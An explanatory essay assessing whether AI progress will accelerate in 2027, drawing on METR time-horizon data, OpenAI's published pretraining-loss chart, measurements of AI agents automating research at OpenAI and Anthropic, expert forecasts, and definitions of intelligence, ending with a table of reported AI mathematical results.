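METR's more serious caution is that its original tasks had answers a program could check, and reasoning models get most of their training on tasks of this kind. For the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did poorly. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The 39-hour figure is therefore not evidence that models can do a week of a manager's job.

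### Why reasoning models sped things up

In late 2024, companies did much more reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that scores a model's attempts. Models also began to reason in writing and used more computing power per answer. Because these changes happened together, Epoch AI says it can't cleanly separate their effects.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of mathematics but had to answer almost immediately. A reasoning model with much the same knowledge can use it to work through a problem before answering.

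Small gains in reliability can also let a model finish much longer tasks. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has even odds of finishing about 13 steps, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time has even odds of finishing about 69. This calculation is too simple, because real agents can repair some of their mistakes, but it helps explain how a model can seem only a bit better in conversation and still handle tasks several times as long.

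AI models can improve without better pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Epoch's own table lists 129 and 147, a slightly smaller gap. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Epoch also looked for the speed-up in four separate metrics and found no sign of it in one, which is based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such restricted conditions. If so, part of the speed-up is limited to the kinds of work that companies train models to do, and progress on other work has been slower.

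The boost could also have been temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of the computing used in training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total computing, but only until it became a large share. A slowdown in 2026 would not have been surprising, but none had appeared by June, and by then pretraining was improving again.

### OpenAI's loss data

On 22 November 2026, nine days before Altman spoke in Las Vegas, OpenAI published measurements that AI companies normally keep secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to support a proposal for common limits on AI development. The measurements covered 13 models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one unreleased model. OpenAI measured how well each base model (the model as it stands after pretraining) predicted a fixed set of OpenAI's own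 code that was not in its training data.

The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The researchers look up the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next, and average over all *N* tokens in the test:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

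A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero. If a model gives the four correct tokens in a snippet probabilities of 90%, 50%, 80% and 5%, their negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 3.00, and the loss is the average, about 1.00. The badly predicted token contributes three quarters of the total, so a model lowers its loss mostly by improving on tokens that are hard to predict rather than easy ones such as closing brackets.

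Reversing the logarithm turns the loss into a kind of average probability, the geometric mean. For the four tokens it is 37%. This only works with the right type of logarithm, and Raschka's explanation of the chart uses the natural one. (With base 2, the same loss would correspond to 50%.)

| | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
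| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The rise from 40% to 47% between GPT-4 and a model that can do research mathematics is larger than it looks, because the advantage multiplies with every token. Over 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

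Predicting code also takes more than remembering common phrases. To guess the next line of an unfamiliar program, it helps to know what the program is for, what the earlier lines did and what mistake the author is about to fix. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program can store text in less space if it can predict it. He argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

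*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes from the chart that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Claims in those years that pretraining had stalled were roughly right about OpenAI's products, though Raschka would say that pretraining had merely become boring.

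The stall then ended. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted the data with two straight lines that meet at a break. In their fit, which excludes the unreleased model, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would have led them to expect the opposite. These formulas, fitted to past training runs, relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computing power typically cuts the loss by a similar percentage, so the absolute gains shrink. If each cut is 11%, for instance, the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.89, then to 0.79, then to 0.70. A company that increased its computing power at a constant rate would therefore see its curve gradually flatten, but OpenAI's became steeper.

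### Explaining the break

The ratio of seven compares 2026 with a period of unusually slow progress. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, slightly more than a fall of 0.022 a year would produce between ChatGPT's launch and February 2026. In effect, OpenAI made one large improvement by March 2023 and then very little until 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. Techkoll is a Swedish site where an AI writes the articles and an editor reviews them.

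The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks catching up explains most of the break and criticised METR for omitting this explanation. gw writes that it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company had also gained a lot of computing power that it had not yet used for a big pretraining run. Once it fixed its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and then scale up quickly, perhaps in several overlapping runs. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat but does not claim that it is definitely true.

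On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. It thought this might partly be because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The companies used different test data, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the shapes of the curves fit gw's account quite well, since Anthropic's loss hadn't stalled and showed a smaller break in its trend.

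The other main explanation is that AI has started to speed up pretraining research. METR favoured this kind of explanation for Anthropic's capability scores. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reported that OpenAI's Codex had contributed to insights about pretraining. Both explanations could be partly true. Catching up would account for a sharp but temporary fall, whereas help from AI should persist and probably grow, so the losses in 2027 will be strong evidence of which mattered more.

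The Epoch Capabilities Index did not rise faster in 2026, which is strange if base models improved so much faster that year. METR has a similar index, the METR Capability Index, and on 5 December three METR researchers reported that neither index showed a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Their possible explanation, as Techkoll describes it, is that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Reasoning models improved greatly at this while their base models stayed the same, and both indexes allow models to write at length. OpenAI may have relied mainly on extra tokens in 2024 and 2025 and more on pretraining in 2026. The total pace would then have stayed about the same while its main source changed. METR published this as a note, which it reviews less than its full reports, so it is a hypothesis for now.

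The loss data in the chart support the claim that one important part of AI progress became seven times faster at one company in 2026, but they don't prove that AI progress as a whole did.

### Objections to the chart

OpenAI chose the test data, and it chose to publish when the loss was falling steeply. It also admits that it held out only a small amount of data. The small sample matters less when comparing models, because they are all tested on the same text and an unusually difficult file raises the loss for all of them. But the sample comes from a single company's code. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of it, newer models might have a lower loss simply because they write in a similar style.

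Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI forecasting, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measuring loss on code. AI companies have been training their models on more and more code, so loss on code could fall much faster than loss on other writing. That would make the base models look more generally intelligent than they are.

Ivanov tested a version of this with 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, from January 2025 to July 2026. He measured the loss of their base models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, using only material newer than the models' training data. The three measures rose and fell closely together, and the choice between them made little difference to how well loss predicted a model's score on Epoch's index. The objection therefore seems weaker than it first appears, but Ivanov could not run OpenAI's models, and a shift towards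 code at OpenAI in early 2026 could still have produced some of the break there. Mowshowitz also doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

Another objection is that the models didn't all use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI's models from GPT-4o onwards used one with about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary as the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so the same text contains fewer of them, and each is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the test code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91 because of the tokenizer alone.

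Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, it understates progress around 2024, because a rise of 0.05 from the tokenizer would cancel more than two years of improvement at the old rate. The stall would have been milder than it looks, and METR's ratio of seven would be too high. The fall of 0.156 a year since February 2026 would still hold unless OpenAI has changed tokenizers again.

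The best objection to this measure is that loss leaves out everything after pretraining. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. OpenAI concedes that letting a model reason in writing does not lower its perplexity. By this measure o3 was no better than GPT-4o, although it was far better at difficult maths problems.

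Ivanov estimates that among open-weight models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones gained about 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, while the best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3. So about 52% of the pace remained when the quality of the base model was held fixed, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for closed models like OpenAI's. As a rule of thumb, though, a forecaster who looks only at pretraining loss will miss about half of what makes the next model better.

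### What the loss data imply about the next models

The unreleased model on OpenAI's chart has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so when Altman spoke in Las Vegas, OpenAI already had a better base model than any it was selling. This is the most direct public evidence for his prediction. A base model still needs post-training before it becomes a product, and OpenAI has not said whether this one will be part of the next class.

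Pachocki's post also links models' losses to their abilities. According to 虎嗅网's summary, models with losses below 0.8 had transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and at about 0.76 they repeatedly produced groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. The average probability of the correct token passes 50% almost exactly in the middle of this range, although there is no known reason why crossing 50% should affect a model's abilities.

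How long the fall to 0.69 takes depends on what caused the break:

- At METR's rate for 2026, a fall of 0.07 takes a little over five months.
- At the average rate between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and September 2026, about 0.06 a year, it takes 14 months. This is the better guide if 2026 was mostly catching up.
- At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it takes more than three years.

gw guesses that the model behind September's major mathematical result was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining run. If that was also the model at 0.76, and September is the starting point, the fast rate reaches 0.69 around February 2027 and the average rate around November. Both dates fall in the year Altman was asked about. Only a return to the stall would push it well beyond 2027, and the unreleased model is already some evidence against that.

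It is much less clear what a model at 0.69 could do. OpenAI worked out its earlier thresholds by looking back at models it had already built, but its range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an educated guess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but a general forecast of strength isn't enough to tell whether the next model can run a laboratory or just write better software.

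Pachocki's boldest forecast is that OpenAI could "conceivably" see an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the one in mathematics. AI would contribute to these discoveries, and a better base model could then help find the next improvement. This is probably the strongest argument for Altman's claim that progress will be faster in 2027 than in 2026.

In pretraining, as in mathematics, a computer can score the result. An AI agent can propose a change, train a small model overnight and check whether the loss went down, without human judgment. But unlike a correct proof, which stays correct, a change that helps a small model often does nothing for a large one. Testing it requires big training runs, which take months and occupy computers that the company wants for other things, so even thousands of AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait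 to use them.

Much of the past progress in AI also seems to have come from the unglamorous work of collecting, filtering and mixing text, rather than from a few brilliant ideas. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public methods and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were tiny next to a commercial training run and used fairly easy tests, so the exact ratio may not hold for OpenAI. AI agents may turn out to be very good at this data work, but the resulting progress would look less like the avalanche in mathematics than Pachocki's comparison suggests.

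If OpenAI keeps publishing its models' losses, Altman's forecast will be easy to check. An avalanche in 2027 should make those losses fall noticeably faster than 0.156 a year.

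## OpenAI's automation of its own research, October 2025 to November 2026

The main reason to expect progress to speed up again in 2027 is that AI now does some of the research that improves AI. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and Pachocki set public deadlines for automating OpenAI's research. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* gives the goals as an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

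TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as wanting to define an automated researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took an automated researcher to mean a system that can handle entire research projects on its own. Pachocki warned that it was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". His warning seems wise, since such a system could be superhuman at some parts of the job and hopeless at others.

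A good enough automated researcher could help build its own successor, which could then help build the next one, in a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully achieved this by late 2026. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet", and OpenAI said it was making progress towards it.

### The intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal on time. It defined an intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

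Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The definition is certainly lenient. It has no minimum success rate, so a system that finished one three-day task in ten could qualify. And the agents still needed a lot of help with much shorter work: over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. (To be fair, human interns also need clear instructions and occasional rescuing.)

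Some of the best evidence in the post is that researchers asked colleagues for help less often. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours, where researchers could get help with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the traffic. These changes suggest that researchers were getting problems fixed without asking a colleague, and observing them didn't require anyone to estimate whether an agent had succeeded.

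OpenAI classified its agents' output using an Epoch AI scheme that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of everything, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of their output. People still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue.

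### The success rates

OpenAI published more figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The subtitle refers to how AI can be strong at one task and weak at another that looks just as hard.

| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
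| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | just over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | just over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

According to the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with agents, grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person, and looked for evidence of each task's outcome. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for the March-to-October comparison, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the September and November success rates don't form a single series.

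This method has obvious weaknesses. The hours are estimates, whereas METR's time horizons are based largely on timing real people. An AI judge may miss mistakes that a researcher would catch. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably favours work that is easy to check, such as getting a program to run, over work such as analysing an experiment, where the quality may not be clear for months.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the researchers presumably learned from experience which ones were worth delegating. An agent that always completes 60% of the easier three-hour tasks and 10% of the harder ones would have a 23% success rate if 26 of every 100 tasks it received were easier ones. If researchers learned to give it 72 easier tasks in every 100, its success rate would rise to 46% without any improvement in the agent.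 Better delegation could in principle account for all of OpenAI's reported improvement, and the company itself cautioned that its figures do not isolate changes in capability.

That almost certainly isn't what happened, because the models also got much better on outside tests over the same months. The doubling could even understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were handing over higher-level and longer work as the year went on, and the tasks within each time band may also have become harder. Testing old and new agents on the same past tasks would settle the question.

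Success rates differed more between kinds of work than they changed over time. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. One likely reason is that monitoring mostly involves recognising familiar problems, while serving code must be both correct and extremely fast on thousands of chips. The average of 46% is therefore of little help to a research manager deciding which jobs to hand over.

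Still, a rise from 23% to 46% can matter more than it sounds, because an agent starts to save time only when it succeeds often enough to make up for the time spent supervising it. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 40 minutes (a made-up figure). When the agent fails, the researcher has lost those 40 minutes and has to do the task by hand. At a 23% success rate, the task takes an average of 2 hours and 59 minutes, so the agent saves about a minute. At 46%, the average is 2 hours and 17 minutes, a saving of about a quarter.

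That may be part of why use rose so steeply. At $2,400 a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year would use $600,000 of AI, valued at what outside customers pay rather than what it costs OpenAI. The figure for October was 62% higher than September's, partly because of price. OpenAI noted that switching to more expensive models raises the figure even if researchers do nothing differently.

Running time is a similarly loose measure, because an agent that makes no progress all night adds as much of it as one that finds something. In mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that by October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher each day, and that more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI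 Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the August figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

### Why finished tasks don't mean equally fast progress

Consider a research project that takes ten weeks. Researchers spend six of them writing code, fixing bugs and reading results, and the other four waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. Agents then make the first part ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. The project now takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 weeks, or 46% of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. (The match with OpenAI's 46% success rate is a coincidence.)

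Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even infinitely fast agents would only cut this project to four weeks, a 2.5-fold speed-up. Any further speed-up would have to come from the work the agents don't do. OpenAI made the same point in September when it said that, as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

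Computing power is probably the most important bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to serving customers or to the training runs for its finished models. Researchers can start other projects while they wait, but those projects need the same chips. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of chips had also grown a lot since 2025, so the increase wasn't due to the agents alone.

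A security decision showed how strong demand for the chips was. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Researchers gave other models enough extra computing to offset about 85% of the drop, whereas many of the chips might have sat idle if chips had been plentiful.

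OpenAI's survey of 101 people is consistent with this. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount, but only 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Respondents seem to consider computing power harder to spare than staff.

The headcount answer also gives a rough idea of how useful the agents are. Someone who is equally happy with ten people without agents or six with them must think agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging them.

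Estimates of how much researchers' speed affects overall progress differ greatly. Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, doubted this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that staff were effectively working about 1.55 times as fast. Redwood also guessed that overall progress would double if researchers did all their work about five times as fast. Anthropic thought a doubling would require staff to be about 40 times as productive, roughly ten times the boost it had observed.

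If progress doubles with every fivefold gain in researchers' speed, a simple formula, then a 1.55-fold gain makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, and the survey's 1.7-fold gain makes it about 1.25 times as fast. If doubling progress instead takes a fortyfold gain, as Anthropic's figure has it, both results would be close to 1.1. These speedups are all small given that the agents run for almost six workdays per researcher every day.

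A good reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI can speed up the slow part too. An agent that catches a bug before a training run starts saves a week of computing, and a discovery that makes training more efficient is as good as buying more chips. If agents also halved the experiment time in the ten-week project, the project would take 2.6 weeks, and the speed-up would rise from 2.2 to 3.8.

The crucial question is whether agents can contribute ideas as well as labour. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped to generate key insights in pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. These are a few recollections about two models, and they deserve less weight than a measurement.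 But if agents have begun to contribute ideas, that matters more for 2027 than the rise from 23% to 46%.

OpenAI's November post lists lines of code changed, research experiments and the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index under the heading "Outputs". This blurs the difference between doing more work and making better models a little, because only the index measures whether the models improved. A company can write twice as much code and run twice as many experiments without improving its products any faster.

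### METR's comparison at Anthropic

METR conducted the most thorough outside study of the same question at Anthropic, and found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

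METR worked backwards from results, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This method avoids guessing how much a finished task is worth, because a bottleneck anywhere in the research would slow the models' improvement. However, scores can also rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance.

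METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, though other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, a group that makes scientific visualisations, METR ruled out one rival explanation, faster growth in the computing used for training. Globaia also describes the gain as coming mainly from AI that helps researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

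Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The lower figure fits the evidence from OpenAI better. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. On Redwood Research's assumption, researchers would have to work almost four times as fast to achieve that, which is roughly the claim Redwood Research didn't believe. If AI accounts for 80% of a speed-up of 1.4 times, researchers only need to work about 1.9 times as fast, close to the 1.7 that OpenAI's survey implies. This is a rough calculation, and agents could easily have improved between Redwood Research's guess and October.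 But as of autumn 2026, a speed-up of 20% to 30% from AI is easier to reconcile with all the numbers than a doubling.

METR saw evidence that outsiders can't see. According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

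Anthropic's public claim was more modest than its private analysis. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low.

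Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings, and the measure differs from OpenAI's success rate, but both companies describe very rapid change over the same half-year.

Altman predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027. A 25% boost that grows to 50% would be enough for that, without a doubling, as long as computing keeps growing and the other sources of progress don't run out. The agents' results make this quite likely, but they are much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI speeds up research so much that human researchers can no longer keep up.

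### Forecasts for 2027 and after

On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

A major reason for Patel's forecast was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress is reasonable evidence, because creative insight had seemed likely to protect people in mathematics for a long time. But mathematicians need very few chips, while AI researchers have to wait for them, so Patel's comparison supports his forecast about how good AI researchers will be more than it supports any forecast about how quickly they will get results.

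Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which he wrote with Matthew Barnett in 2025, gives some of his reasons. It argues that a researcher's job involves much more than abstract reasoning, so AI that could do all of it could already do a great many other jobs. On that view, AI can't automate research early and then use it to automate everything else.

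OpenAI's uneven success rates roughly fit Erdil's argument. Agents do very well at watching training runs and much worse at writing serving code, and they do very little high-level planning. Even so, a one-in-five chance within about two years is not negligible, especially as an estimate from the side of the debate that expects slow progress.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally estimated a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, Digg reported on 25 November in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By this he means roughly an AI that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. His forecast has been unusually stable, as he was already naming dates around 2028 in 2011, when language models could barely write a paragraph.

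Legg and Erdil disagree less than their percentages suggest, because an AI could match a typical person at most mental work in 2027 and still be far from matching the best expert in every field. It could also reach the typical person's level without runaway acceleration. Patel's forecast is the most demanding of the three for the next couple of years, because it requires AI to equal the best researchers in the field where the companies' staff still complain about its judgment.

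## Whether the next models could be the smartest thing known

Testing Altman's prediction requires deciding what counts as smart and what OpenAI's next models must be smarter than. Depending on the answers, the prediction could be very bold or could describe something existing models have already achieved.

### Smarter than what

AI models have had broader general knowledge than any one person for years. Few people, if any, could translate a Korean contract, repair a database and talk through a chemistry paper in the same morning, and people ask ChatGPT to do such things every day. If Altman meant only that the next models would know more than any individual, that is already true of GPT-6.2 Astra.

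Outperforming the best expert in each field is much harder. A model would have to be better at number theory than the best number theorist, better at diagnosis than the best doctor, and so on. This is probably the most natural reading of Altman's words, because if one physicist is still better at physics than the model, humanity knows of something smarter, at least about physics.

A whole research community is even harder to beat. Thousands of people divide up the work, catch each other's mistakes and remember which approaches failed decades ago. No single mathematician could have produced modern mathematics, so the community has a good claim to be the smartest thing known at present. But AI agents can also work in groups. Altman discussed swarms of agents with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*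 (2026). Comparing ten thousand agents with one professor would be unfair, so a fair test of which is smarter would give both sides a similar budget of time or money.

Mzekandaba's version of the quotation compares OpenAI's next models with rival AI models. That sounds like an easier standard to meet, but OpenAI can't be sure of meeting it, because Anthropic's models contributed to two of the four most famous mathematical results of the autumn.

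### What "smartest" could mean

"Smartest" could reasonably mean at least four things here: getting the best results on the hardest problems, being good at the widest range of things, making the fewest mistakes, or needing the least experience to learn something new. People often have one of these strengths without the others. A brilliant topologist, for example, may be bad at using spreadsheets.

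Some researchers have tried to fold all of this into one number. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind worked on the problem two decades ago with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

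Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and where the total reward available is at most 1. The agent acts in an environment, sees what happens and collects rewards, and V is the total reward it can expect. The formula multiplies each V by a weight and adds up the results.

The weight depends on K, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Every extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the score, but an agent needs to do well in many of them to score highly.

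Nobody can calculate this number, for AI or for people. To find K, a researcher would have to check whether any program shorter than the best one found so far produces the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. So a researcher can find a short program but can't always be sure that no shorter one exists. There are also infinitely many environments to test.

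The choice of weights is debatable as well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the definition as a conscientious effort but "cannot sympathize with their appeal to Occam's razor", the principle that favours simple explanations. The complaint is reasonable, because Occam's razor is a good rule for guessing which theory is true, but it is much less clear why doing well in simple worlds should count more than doing well in complicated ones. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so changing the language could change which of two agents scores higher.

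These weights would probably make today's models look more intelligent than they are. A program that checks proofs is fairly short, whereas a simulation of a wedding would be enormous, so mathematics would count for vastly more than weddings.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, doing brilliantly in one kind of environment isn't enough to support Altman's claim. But nobody can compute the definition's score, so the four meanings need separate tests.

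### The hardest problems

AI has done best by this measure. These are the main results from 8 September to 5 December 2026:

| Date | Result | Model | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean |
| 6 October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean code for about 45% of the papers |
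| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Anthropic's Claude, guided by a mathematician | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| 2 December | The invariant subspace problem has a negative answer | Unreleased Anthropic model | Lean, and a paper short enough to read |
| 4 December | The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false | Unreleased OpenAI model | Lean for the main result |
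| 5 December | Some cryptography now in use has mathematical weaknesses | Unreleased models from both companies | Britain's cybersecurity agency; methods still secret |

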